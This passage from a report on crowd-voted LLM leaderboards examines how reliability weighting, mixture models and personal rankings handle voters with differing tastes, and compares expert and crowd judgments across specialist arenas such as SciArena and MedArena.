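| Aczel and colleagues' method | They count for almost nothing | about 174 |

The two results of 174 use the scale on which a majority voter's factor is 1. They reflect only the majority's taste, as if the other twenty people had agreed or had never voted. This happens because, as Jin and colleagues show, giving a voter the opposite scores is the same as giving that voter a negative factor. They use negative factors to model hostile voters, but a careful person with the opposite taste would cast the same votes as a hostile one, so no formula of this kind can tell them apart.

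A nearly even split makes the problem worse. With 51 voters favoring A and 49 favoring B, ordinary Bradley-Terry would put A ahead by 3 points, but Crowd-BT would still put A ahead by 174. If two of A's voters switched to B, B would lead by 174.

In practice, minorities rarely want the exact opposite of what everyone else wants, but milder differences also reduce their influence. If a careful voter's scores vary as much as the shared scores but have a correlation of only 0.3 with them, that voter's factor is about 0.3. A voter whose preferences are unrelated to the majority's gets a factor of about 0, the same as someone who votes by tossing a coin.

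Liu and colleagues suggest that an arena could warn or exclude voters with low factors and reward those with high ones. This would be a mistake on a site like Arena, because it would reward voters for guessing what the majority likes, and their agreement would then look like evidence that the ranking was right.

### Telling carelessness from taste

Researchers who collect labels for training AI have faced the same problem. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) found that people labelling sounds in recordings often disagreed even though they seemed diligent. The researchers suspected that the labellers heard the sounds differently, but could not confirm this from the labels alone. Simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025) show that standard reliability models can underrate good annotators when a minority consistently disagrees. Estimating a separate right answer for each group recovered most of the minority's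 answers, even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. But some items had too few minority annotators to distinguish disagreement from spam.

A better test is whether people agree with themselves. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes earlier work that used this to separate stable opinions from noise. An arena could fit a voter's preferences on most of their votes and try to predict the rest, which should work for someone who always prefers blunt answers but not for someone voting at random. This again requires many votes from each person. Always clicking the left button is also consistent, so the arena would have to check for such habits separately. Attention checks can mislead too, since *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that genuine annotators sometimes fail them for innocent reasons.

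### When is there one true order?

Reliability weighting makes sense when voters are trying to find the same answer. Xie and colleagues limit their method to such tasks. One example is judging how hard a delivery route is, where couriers may differ in expertise but the route takes a certain amount of effort. Crowd-BT and Jin and colleagues' model were also tested on tasks with reference answers, about reading difficulty and population. On Arena, the closest equivalents are math problems, factual questions and code that either runs or fails.

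The assumption is much weaker for tone or creative writing. If one person wants a funny wedding speech and another wants a moving one, neither is making a mistake. Many requests involve both fact and taste. A cover letter can get the applicant's dates wrong, which is an error, or sound too confident, which is a matter of taste.

Even when one answer is correct, most voters may choose another. Yu and colleagues imagine a coding expert and two general judges comparing a correct but terse program with a polished one that has a fatal bug. The expert chooses the correct program 62% of the time and each general judge chooses it 15% of the time, so the correct program gets 31% of the votes. A method that measures reliability by agreement would rate the expert as the least reliable of the three.

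It is safer to measure reliability with something other than agreement. In Aczel and colleagues' image study, some raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and screen quality. With only these raters included, the method that ignored rater quality found the reference winner 98.9% of the time, almost as often as the reliability model did with all raters. An arena could use battles on math problems with known answers to find voters who often choose a wrong answer over a right one. It could then give their votes less weight on other math problems, but not on wedding speeches, because math mistakes are weak evidence that a voter's preferences between speeches are unreliable.

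## Can voters be sorted into types, or given rankings of their own?

A reliability factor measures how closely a voter follows one shared ranking, so it can't distinguish a careful voter with different preferences from a careless one. In a mixture model, each voter belongs to one of several hidden types, and each type has its own ranking. The eighty voters who like warm answers and the twenty who like blunt ones would each get a ranking, and neither group would be treated as careless.

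Fang and colleagues write the mixture of Bradley-Terry models as a weighted average. With two types that have shares w and 1 − w,

P(A beats B) = w / (1 + e^(b₁ − a₁)) + (1 − w) / (1 + e^(b₂ − a₂))

where a₁ and b₁ are the two models' scores among type 1 voters, and a₂ and b₂ are their scores among type 2 voters. Nobody tells the software who belongs to which type. It has to work out the shares and both sets of scores from the votes.

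### Guess, refit, repeat

The usual method is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM. It starts with a provisional share and ranking for each type, and uses them to calculate how likely each voter is to belong to each type. Suppose the two types are equally common, and A beats B 80% of the time among type 1 voters and 30% of the time among type 2 voters. If someone votes for A, the chance that this person is type 1 is

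0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

Further votes by the same person multiply in the same way.

| One person's votes | Chance of type 1 |
|---|---|
| One for A | 73% |
| Two for A, one for B | 67% |
| Three for A | 95% |

EM then refits the rankings. If a voter is 95% likely to be type 1, each of that person's votes counts as 0.95 of a vote in the type 1 ranking and 0.05 in the type 2 ranking. The new estimate of type 1's share of voters is the average of all voters' chances of being type 1. EM then recalculates each voter's chances from the new shares and rankings, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

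The two provisional rankings have to differ. If they were identical, a vote would provide no evidence about its voter's type, both refits would weight the votes the same way, and the rankings would stay identical. Different starting points can lead to different final answers, so people usually run EM several times and keep the best fit. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, warn that EM is often slow and that it is unclear whether its answers approach the truth as the data grow.

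In preference learning, *RE-PO* (2025) uses the same algorithm to estimate annotators' reliability, where the hidden variable is whether each recorded preference is correct. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), some researchers use EM-style methods to find hidden types of user and train a chatbot to suit each type.

Types as different as those in the example are easy to tell apart. If A instead wins 57% of type 1's votes and 43% of type 2's, a difference of about 100 Arena points, three votes for A raise the chance that a voter is type 1 to only 70%. Most Arena voters cast no more than a few votes, and rarely on the same two models, so EM would leave most of them unsorted. It could still estimate the types' shares and rankings, because that requires enough information only in all the votes combined, not in each voter's.

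### What one vote per person reveals

Moondra and colleagues had no voter identities in their Arena data, so they treated each vote as coming from a separate user. Without voter identities, the only evidence about voter types is how often each model beats each of the others.

Win rates alone can reveal hidden types of voters. Suppose half of all voters put A one unit (174 points) above B and B one unit above C, while the other half see no difference between the three. A then beats B 61.6% of the time, which is odds of 1.6 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. If one score per model were enough, A would beat C at 1.6 × 1.6, or 2.56 to 1, which is 72%. The mixture of voters gives 69% instead, and fitting a mixture model uses gaps like this to detect the types.

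With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win rate. A two-type mixture has 2n − 1 unknowns, which are n − 1 free scores for each type and the share of voters who belong to the first type.

| Models | Win rates | Unknowns with two types |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 39 |
| 427 | 90,951 | 853 |

With three or four models, there are more unknowns than win rates, so many different mixtures fit equally well. With five or more, there are enough win rates to allow a single answer, but that alone does not guarantee one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that with at least five models, the exact win rates of all pairs determine both rankings and the share, except in special cases that have zero probability of occurring in a randomly drawn mixture. Swapping the names of the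 two types does not count as a different answer.

Their proof turns the win rates into polynomial equations. For one example with five models, algebra software confirmed that the equations had only two solutions, which were the same mixture with the two types' names swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost all other examples, and each additional model adds equations that are simple to solve. Zhang and colleagues left open what happens with three or more types.

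Zhao and Xia had already proved that there are special cases in which pairwise votes cannot identify two types of voter. For example, suppose half of the voters have some set of scores and the other half have exactly the opposite scores. Every pair then splits evenly, whatever the scores are, so it is impossible to tell from the votes what either half prefers. A real crowd is unlikely to be balanced so exactly, but the closer it is to this balance, the more votes a fit needs.

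Even ordinary mixtures take many votes to detect. It takes about 1,000 votes on A against C to distinguish the three-point gap between 72% and 69% from chance. Arena's text leaderboard averaged about 100 votes per pair in November 2026, and many pairs had none. Fitting a mixture to thousands of pairs at once can pool their evidence, but it can't distinguish hidden types of voter from hidden types of prompt, because both would produce the same gaps. The similarities between related models that Bakshi and colleagues measured might produce them too.

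### Longer answers from each voter

A voter who ranks several models at once reveals more than one who compares a single pair, because all the comparisons in that ranking come from the same person. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to such rankings. Under Plackett-Luce, the voter picks a favourite, with each model's chance of being picked proportional to its strength, then picks from the remaining models in the same way until none are left.

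| What each voter supplies | What the data can identify |
|---|---|
| The better of two | Two types, almost always, with five or more models |
| The best of three | Two types, almost always, with four or more models |
| A ranking of four | Two types, always |

The first two results are from Zhang and colleagues, and the last is from Zhao and Xia. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) shows that if every voter ranks all m models, two types are always identifiable when there are at least four models. Some mixtures are ambiguous once the number of types reaches (m + 1)/2, which means six types for ten models. In almost all cases, though, full rankings of ten models can identify as many as 24 types.

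Voters' tastes may also vary continuously instead of falling into types. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies voters whose valuations of the models follow a bell-shaped distribution, in which someone who likes one model may also tend to like another. It proves that for three or more models, infinitely many such populations produce the same pairwise win rates, but they can be distinguished by asking voters to pick the best of three models.

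For example, suppose that A1 and A2 are sister models, C is unrelated, and votes between any two of them split evenly. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, each model gets a third of the votes when all three appear together. If everyone who likes A1 likes A2 about equally, C gets half of the votes and A1 and A2 get a quarter each. Arena operators could therefore learn a good deal about how tastes are related by occasionally showing three answers instead of two, though visitors would have to read more.

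### Factions that pairwise votes cannot show

The positive results for pairwise votes depend on each type following the Bradley-Terry formula. Haghtalab and colleagues instead give each person a fixed ranking. Their two imaginary crowds produce the same result for every pair of models, with the one that comes first in the alphabet winning 60% of the votes. But 40% of the divided crowd rank model f first, while everyone in the varied crowd ranks it fourth out of six.

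A two-type mixture fitted to the varied crowd's votes would misdescribe its voters, even though six models give 15 win rates and the mixture has only 11 unknowns. It could match all 15 rates as closely as we like with 60% of voters who nearly always prefer the alphabetically earlier model and 40% who nearly always prefer the later one. It could match them equally well with 20% who prefer the earlier model and 80% who toss a coin. Neither mixture resembles the varied crowd, where nobody votes at random and nobody ranks f first or last. More votes would not expose the error, because they would only confirm that the earlier model wins 60% of the time in each pair.

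*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, no standard method of fitting anonymous votes can recover how much an answer's value varies between users, even with unlimited training data.

### What a second vote adds

Linking two votes by the same person makes it possible to separate lasting disagreement from chance. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that the lasting part can be calculated from how often two different people disagree about a pair and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier vote.

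Suppose model A wins 64% of the votes against model B. Two randomly chosen voters then disagree 46% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.36). If every voter has the same 64% chance of choosing A, two votes by one person on the same pair also disagree 46% of the time, so the gap between the two rates is zero. If 64% of voters always choose A and the rest always choose B, one person's two votes never disagree, and the gap is 46 percentage points. With 1,000 people who each judge the pair twice, an arena could measure the gap to within about three percentage points.

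If people repeat their first verdict from memory, though, a random choice will look like a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues also point out that a forced choice can hide a third kind of voter, who has no preference. Arena lets voters declare a tie, which solves at least part of that problem.

A second vote on a different question can help too, if the same qualities can be used to describe the answers to both. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of numbers, which might represent qualities such as warmth or length, and each voter by a list of weights on those numbers. A voter's benefit from an answer is the weighted sum of its numbers. The paper proves that one comparison per voter identifies the average weights but not how much the weights vary among voters. Two comparisons per voter identify the whole distribution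 of weights, and so does one comparison if voters also say whether their preference is strong.

This is more hopeful than the results of Gölz and colleagues and of Aiyer and Shao, who found that one vote per person was not enough. The results differ because Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's weights have the same overall size, which rules out a minority that cares more than everyone else. They also assume that the researcher can choose pairs of answers that differ in any combination of qualities. Arena has much less control over how the answers differ, because it chooses the models but visitors choose the prompts.

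### A ranking for each of 115 users

The most direct approach is to rank the models separately for each voter, without sorting voters into types. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) did this with LMSYS's early release of 33,000 conversations, which covers 20 models. Of the release's 13,383 users, the study kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. These users averaged 59 votes, and the most active had 380.

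The researchers calculated two rankings for each user, one with the Bradley-Terry model and one with the older Elo procedure, then compared both with the rankings for all users.

| Method | Average rank correlation with the overall ranking | Users below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.04 | 94% |
| Elo | 0.43 | 70% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most people. They think Bradley-Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo smooths towards the aggregate.

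The data don't support that explanation. Each user's Elo ratings came only from that user's votes, and every model started with the same 1,000 points. Smoothing could therefore pull the ratings towards equality, but not towards the overall ranking, which the procedure never used. If people's votes had been unrelated to the overall ranking, Elo would also have given an average correlation close to zero. The 0.43 shows that the votes agree with the overall ranking to some extent, so the 0.04 must be due in large part to how Bradley-Terry was fitted.

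That method works poorly on small samples because a model that wins or loses all its votes gets no finite score, as happens in the smallest language groups. If 20 equally good models met at random with no ties, about two of them would win or lose every vote in a sample of 59, and about eight would do so in a sample of 25. Differences in quality would raise these numbers, and ties would lower them. Elo scores stay finite because each vote moves a rating by at most 32 points.

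Even the finite scores are very uncertain. With 59 votes, each of the 20 models appears about six times. A vote is most informative when the two models are evenly matched, and six such votes still leave a standard error of about 140 points, or a 95% interval of roughly ±280. This interval is wider than the 277-point span of all 52 models in the 2025 data.

Much of the gap between the correlation of 0.43 and a perfect 1 would probably appear even if all 115 users had exactly the same tastes. In that case, an error of 140 points would reduce the correlation to about 0.5 if the true scores were evenly spread over 300 points, and to about 0.6 if they were spread over 400. Most users probably had fewer votes than the average of 59, because a few very active people raise it, and this would lower both figures further.

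The significance tests in *Personalized Benchmarking* don't show whether users disagree, because they compare the correlations with zero. A better test would compare them with the correlations for simulated users who all share one ranking. A researcher could keep each user's list of matches, replace every vote with a random draw from the overall win and tie rates, and calculate both rankings again. If the simulated users also had an average correlation of 0.43 under Elo, the real users' results would be no evidence of personal taste. If the simulated average were 0.6, the difference would suggest real disagreement, although some of it could come from the users' prompts. The simulation would also show whether the Bradley-Terry fit gives a correlation near zero even for people who agree completely.

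### Borrowing from other voters

A user with 59 votes does not have to choose between a noisy personal ranking and the overall one. Shrinkage combines them:

personal score = overall score + k × (the user's own score − overall score)

k = t² / (t² + e²)

Here t is the typical size of real differences between a user's scores and the overall scores, and e is the error in the user's own scores. If t is 50 points and e is 140, then k is about 0.11. If a user's own votes place a model 200 points above its overall score, the model would move up by only 23 points. For the user's own votes to count as much as the overall ranking, e would have to fall to 50 points. That takes about 48 votes per model, or 480 votes for 20 models.

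The software can estimate t from the votes, as HUMAINE's software does for demographic groups. If users' scores vary no more than chance predicts, t is zero and everyone gets the overall ranking. Fang and colleagues describe two common ways to keep scores finite: a penalty on large scores and a prior assumption about typical ones. In their simplest form, both pull all models' scores towards the same value. For personal rankings, pulling each model's score towards its overall score is better, because other people's votes are the best evidence about a model the user has hardly tried.

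Other information about a user can improve the initial estimate of their personal scores. Gârbacea and colleagues described each person by 10 numbers for the topics of their prompts and 768 for their writing style, then trained neural networks on 97 users to predict personal scores from these numbers. For the other 18 users, the average error was 35% lower under Elo and 12% lower under Bradley-Terry than when every user was assigned the average score.

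These gains are probably overstated. The researchers chose the network design that had the lowest error on the same 18 users they used to measure the gains, and with 778 numbers per person and only 97 people to learn from, some designs will do well by luck. Elo ratings also spread further from 1,000 the more a person votes, so a network could do better by using the mix of topics to predict who votes a lot, without learning anything about which models they like. A fairer test would set aside users not used to choose the design and check whether the predicted scores forecast their actual votes better than the overall ranking does.

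Another way to get by with fewer votes is to describe people by a few broad preferences instead of a score for every model. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for such preferences in 18,319 votes from the same early release. They showed GPT-4o each pair of answers and the winner, and asked it why the voter might have preferred that answer. After merging similar reasons and dropping rare ones, they had 21 categories, such as clarity, accuracy and humour. Fifty people recruited online judged a sample of the votes and chose GPT-4o's reason as an explanation more than 70% of the time.

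The 21 categories cover 89% of the 4,469 different reasons that GPT-4o gave. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not group the votes by person, so this figure doesn't show how much people differ, though they describe it as 89% of the variation between individuals. Still, in an arena with 427 models, estimating 21 weights per user would be far easier than estimating 426 scores.

They also calculated an Elo ranking from the votes in each category. For conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first, GPT-4 fell from first overall to third, and Google's PaLM 2 fell from sixth overall to fourteenth. These rankings are partly circular, because GPT-4o saw which answer had won before it named the reason. A win for a short answer could be counted under conciseness, but a loss to a long answer was more likely to be counted under thoroughness. Models that write briefly would then do well in the conciseness ranking regardless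 of what people wanted. An arena could avoid this by asking visitors whether they want short answers before showing them any, and then counting all their votes, including those for longer answers.

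## Do experts and the crowd rank models the same way?

Like the groups who judged the political debates, experts and the crowd can often disagree on individual votes and still produce the same ranking. If each voter in both groups independently has a 65% chance of choosing the better of two models, an expert and an ordinary voter would agree on only 54.5% of battles (0.65² + 0.35²). But 100 votes from either group would put the better model ahead more than 99% of the time.

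Experts and the crowd can also agree on almost every vote and still rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose they make the same choice in 98% of battles, and in the other 2% the crowd chooses model A while the experts choose model B. If A wins 51% of the crowd's votes, it wins only 49% of the experts'. Researchers therefore have to compare the totals as well as the individual votes to find out whether two groups rank models alike.

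### Berkeley students check the crowd

Chiang and colleagues were the first to check Arena's votes, in their 2024 paper. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their experts were Berkeley graduate students, who saw the same prompts and answers without the models' names and were told to check facts with a search engine. Each verdict took three to five minutes.

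The original voters agreed with the experts on 73% to 83% of battles, and the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, even unrelated verdicts would often match. Against Llama, it won 81.2% of the crowd's votes and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those shares would agree 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The table gives this expected agreement for every pair of judges, treating each verdict as a win or a loss.

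| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected from the win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79% | 76% |

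On the Llama battles, the crowd and the first expert agreed no more often than expected by chance. On the GPT-3.5 battles, the second expert agreed more often with the crowd than with the other expert. These comparisons are rough because each agreement rate has a margin of error of at least six percentage points. Still, they support the crowd much less strongly than "83% agreement" suggests.

The totals are more reassuring, because both groups ranked GPT-4 Turbo first, though the experts gave it a larger lead. The crowd's votes put it 254 points ahead of Llama and 203 ahead of GPT-3.5, while the experts' votes put it 329 to 370 points ahead of Llama and 269 to 370 ahead of GPT-3.5. More careful voting would have this effect, because careless votes pull win rates towards 50%. However, GPT-4 Turbo was so much better than its opponents that the two groups were unlikely to disagree on the winner.

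Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the crowd's extra disagreement to factual errors that voters overlooked, and the experts' disagreement with each other mainly to prompts without a single right answer. Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't show that the experts caught these errors because of their expertise. A computer science student has no special knowledge of pet care or law, and an ordinary voter with four minutes and a search engine might have caught them too.

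Agreement rates also depend on how researchers count ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers to a fixed set of questions. Pairs of these judges agreed about 81% of the time when both picked a winner, but 63% when ties also counted as verdicts. The crowd didn't judge the same answers, so the MT-Bench votes can't be used to compare the crowd with experts directly.

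Machine translation is a clearer case of experts and crowd workers ranking systems differently. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations from the best systems in a 2020 competition. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Both groups judged translations from the same competition, so different source texts can't explain the disagreement. But the professionals also followed a more detailed procedure, so their training may not be the only cause.

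### Researchers as judges

In 2025 and 2026 several teams built arenas for specialists. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers compared answers to questions about scientific literature, such as the challenges of characterising large RNA molecules. The site finds relevant papers, gives the same excerpts to two models and strips the formatting from their answers. The panel began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The January 2026 ranking is based on 20,832 votes.

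For 400 battles, a second expert from a similar field judged the same two answers and agreed with the first 82% of the time. When researchers judged their own battles again after at least two weeks, they repeated their verdicts 94% of the time. They disagreed with each other three times as often as with themselves, which suggests that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in judgement. However, some may have remembered their first verdict.

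SciArena also accepted votes from the public. Zhao and colleagues sampled 150 of these but didn't know the subject well enough to assess 17. Of the other 133, they judged 9% wrong and 17% debatable. They knew how each person had voted, which may have made them more forgiving than a second expert who voted without seeing the first vote.

Experts seem to agree much less about which research ideas are promising. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers, who compared proposals by 24 AI systems. Every system received the same abstracts, and the researchers chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in. Two experts made the same choice 56.8% of the time, while random guessing would match an expert's choice 50.6% of the time.

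The ranking was far more stable than the individual votes. When the researchers recalculated it 200 times, each time with a random half of the experts, the average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.98. Including each half's votes in the full ranking raises the correlation, but two separate halves would probably still agree closely because the systems' scores spanned 619 points. This resembles the 65% example, since judges who each chose the better proposal 68% of the time would agree on about 57% of battles.

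The experts may have agreed more than the 56.8% figure suggests. As a judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched 72.6% of their verdicts. If experts voted independently and agreed on only 56.8% of battles, even a perfect predictor could match no more than about 68%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. An agreement rate of 56.8% would normally give a value much closer to 0. The battles with two judges may have been unusually difficult, or the calculations may have treated ties differently.

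In small trials, four biologists and four physicists compared ideas in their own subjects. Both groups ranked four of the systems in the same order as the computer scientists had. Each expert cast about 50 votes, so the trials could confirm large gaps between systems but not small ones.

### Clinicians as judges

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) opened *MedArena* to clinicians only and verified the credentials of its American users. By November 1, 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models, spending a median of 55 seconds on each vote. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranked first, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 finished 122 points behind GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. On Arena Expert, which selects prompts rather than voters, reasoning models had generally gained. Clinicians voted on answers to their own questions, so MedArena's votes can't show how often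 two clinicians would agree.

BiomedArena, a joint project of LMArena and the company DataTecnica, is for biomedical researchers. LMArena's *Introducing BiomedArena* reports that scientists at the US National Institutes of Health already use it, but gives no number of judges or votes, no agreement rate and no ranking. The project builds on a test called CARDBiomedBench, which involves no voting and so can't supply the missing data. *BiomedBench Suite*, by Koretsky, Willey and colleagues, describes the test as 68,000 expert-curated questions and answers about neurodegenerative disease, used to score models on accuracy.

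### Removing the outsiders

For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) recruited 678 people through advertising associations to compare campaign ideas and insights from 16 models for 100 brands. The participants made 11,012 comparisons. A small minority of them didn't work in the industry, and the ranking was "essentially unchanged" when they were left out.

Outsiders were too small a minority to change the result much, so it is weak evidence that they share the professionals' taste. Suppose outsiders cast 5% of the votes, and model A wins 55% of the professionals' votes against model B but only 45% of the outsiders'. A then wins 54.5% of all votes. Removing the outsiders raises its lead by only one point, even though the two groups prefer different models. A better test would recruit several hundred outsiders and give them the same pairs of ideas.

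The professionals had only weak preferences among the models. Their top-ranked model, DeepSeek Chat, led the lowest-ranked, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 78 points, which means it would win only 61% of direct matches between the two. Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower among Britons and Australians. But if Americans cast a third of the votes, each model's score in their ranking would have a margin of error of about ±30 points, so chance could explain much of the difference between countries.

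### Errors, fluency and footnotes

Specialists should rank models differently from the crowd if they notice mistakes that others miss, and some evidence suggests that the crowd misses many. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. AI agents had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and found 87% of them true. Answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would include at least one false claim, but errors probably cluster, which would lower that share.

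Models that won more votes were only slightly more accurate. Voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models made fewer false claims. Judges who checked every claim would probably rank some models differently than voters did. Arena's accuracy scores can't be used to predict that ranking, because they give every false claim the same weight, whether it is a wrong release date or a wrong drug dose.

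Experts and the crowd can rank two models differently just because experts notice more errors. Suppose model A writes more fluently than model B but makes a serious error in 25% of its answers, compared with 10% for B. Voters who notice an error in only one of the two answers vote for the other, and A wins 55% of the remaining votes. If the crowd notices one error in five, A gets 53% of the crowd's votes and leads B by 22 Elo points. If experts notice four in five, A gets 48% of their votes and trails by 16 points.

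Experts may also respond differently to style. The estimated effect of answer length on votes was 0.14 on the Bradley-Terry scale in SciArena, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena. The difference is sharper for citations. In Search Arena, which compares models that can search the web, users rewarded irrelevant citations (0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). The researchers who vote in SciArena rewarded supporting citations (0.16) but penalised irrelevant or contradictory ones by about the same amount.

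That is good evidence that SciArena's voters read the citations, but expertise may not be the only reason for the contrast. People who ask for a literature review have a practical reason to care about references, and SciArena had already removed bold text and bullet points from its answers.

Specialists also respond to presentation. MedArena's clinicians tended to favour answers with more bold text and fewer lists. Controlling for style moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first place to third and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 50 points, although the overall ranking stayed similar. In Ideation Arena, when two systems had similar scores, the experts chose the longer proposal 56% of the time, though they may have liked the extra detail rather than the length.

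### Different people or different questions?

The main results of these specialist arenas don't include a rank correlation with Arena's general leaderboard. Anyone could calculate one from Arena's published history, but a low correlation would be hard to interpret because specialists also ask different questions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the paid members of the public in HUMAINE but finished 90 points behind o3 in SciArena. HUMAINE's participants often chatted about sport and cooking, while SciArena's asked for research summaries, so the two groups might have ranked the models identically if they had judged the same answers.

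A crossed design would separate the two explanations. Researchers would collect prompts from both experts and the crowd, generate answers to all of them, and have both groups judge every pair of answers. The table shows an invented result for models A and B.

| A's share of the votes | Prompts from the crowd | Prompts from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd votes | 55% | 48% |
| Experts vote | 54% | 47% |

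Comparing a general arena with a specialist one uses only two of these four numbers, the crowd's votes on its own prompts (55%) and the experts' votes on theirs (47%). Seven of the eight percentage points between them come from the prompts and only one comes from the judges, so little of the difference reflects disagreement between experts and the crowd. Chiang and colleagues' check covers only the first column, and its experts received instructions that the crowd did not.

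In a study comparing experts with the crowd, the people who wrote the prompts shouldn't be among the judges, because they know what they wanted and the others have to guess. Both groups should have the same time and instructions. Letting a random half of each group use a search engine would show whether experts do better because of what they know or because they check the answers. Judges also need a way to say that they can't tell, since even SciArena's researchers couldn't assess 17 of the 150 votes they sampled.

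The study would take substantial effort but would be feasible. To rank ten models with intervals of about ±20 points, each of the four cells would need around 5,300 votes. At four minutes per vote, the experts' half would take about 700 hours. A smaller version could test only two or three models that general and specialist leaderboards rank in different orders.

### An expert's vote is still a preference

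If a crossed study found that experts and the crowd rank the same answers differently, the experts' ranking would not necessarily be correct. Experts' knowledge gives them a clear advantage on questions with checkable answers. But when computer scientists judged whether a research idea deserves a year of work, they disagreed so often that a single expert's vote was weak evidence. Averaging many votes makes the panel's preference more certain, but it can't show that the preferred ideas would succeed.

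Experts also vote for many reasons besides accuracy. MedArena's clinicians explained 153 of their votes, and about a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, compared with a fifth that mentioned accuracy. According to the July 2026 update to Ai2's *SciArena* (2025), 23.4% of researchers' explanations concerned the quality of citations and only 5.0% concerned factual accuracy. Experts may still care about accuracy, since a voter who thinks both answers are correct has to choose on other grounds, and checking a citation is partly a way of checking facts.

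The best evidence against treating expert votes as the truth comes from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose the better of two anonymous answers and also rate answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmfulness. A negative rating marks a clinically meaningful failure. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports 26,804 votes and more than 376,000 ratings from over 736 clinicians, covering 13 models.

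In an earlier set of 18,685 votes, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues) found that models clinicians often preferred could still fail at substantial rates on accuracy and harmfulness. The failures also varied by medical specialty, so a model with a good overall record could be risky in one field. One reason preferred models can still fail is that a vote only compares two answers. If both are dangerous, the less dangerous one still wins and earns as many points as a safe answer would.

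Experts may also prefer different answers than the people who will use them. MedArena's prompts include a request to explain levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, to a patient. A doctor can tell whether the explanation is correct, but may find a clear one too simple or fail to notice a word that patients don't know. To choose a model for this task, a hospital would need doctors to check the explanations for errors and patients to say which ones they understood.

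## What can a leaderboard publish when its voters disagree?

If doctors and patients prefer different models, a single ranking has to blend their preferences or follow whichever group votes more. Researchers have instead proposed publishing several rankings, one ranking that reserves places near the top for minorities' favourites, or a set of probabilities for picking a model at random.

### Several rankings

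Moondra and colleagues, who argued that language splits Arena's voters, propose a small "portfolio" of rankings. They judge a portfolio by its coverage, the share of votes for which at least one of its rankings gave the actual winner at least a chosen chance of winning, such as 65%.

A greedy algorithm selects from 389 candidates, the pooled ranking and 388 rankings for particular languages and tasks. It first picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until it reaches a target such as 95%. Suppose ranking R covers 50 of 100 votes, S covers 45 and T covers 30. If R covers 40 of S's votes but none of T's, the algorithm picks R and then T, because T adds 30 votes and S adds only five.

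This method can produce a larger portfolio than necessary, but a slower, more thorough search never reduced it by more than one ranking. It produced the five rankings that cover over 96% of votes at the 65% threshold, compared with 21% for the pooled ranking. The method needs only votes labelled by language and task, so an arena could apply it to its existing data.

High coverage can't show that types of voter exist, because coverage matches each vote to a ranking after the result is known. Suppose we list the 52 models alphabetically, with 512 points between neighbours. This ranking gives the alphabetically earlier model at least a 95% chance of winning any match, and the reverse ranking gives the later model the same chance. Together the two rankings cover every vote with a winner, even if every voter chose by tossing a coin.

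The portfolios that Moondra and colleagues found have a similar weakness. The table shows how many rankings the greedy algorithm needed to cover 95% of votes.

| Chance a ranking must give the winner | Rankings needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 65% | 5 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 95% | 7 |

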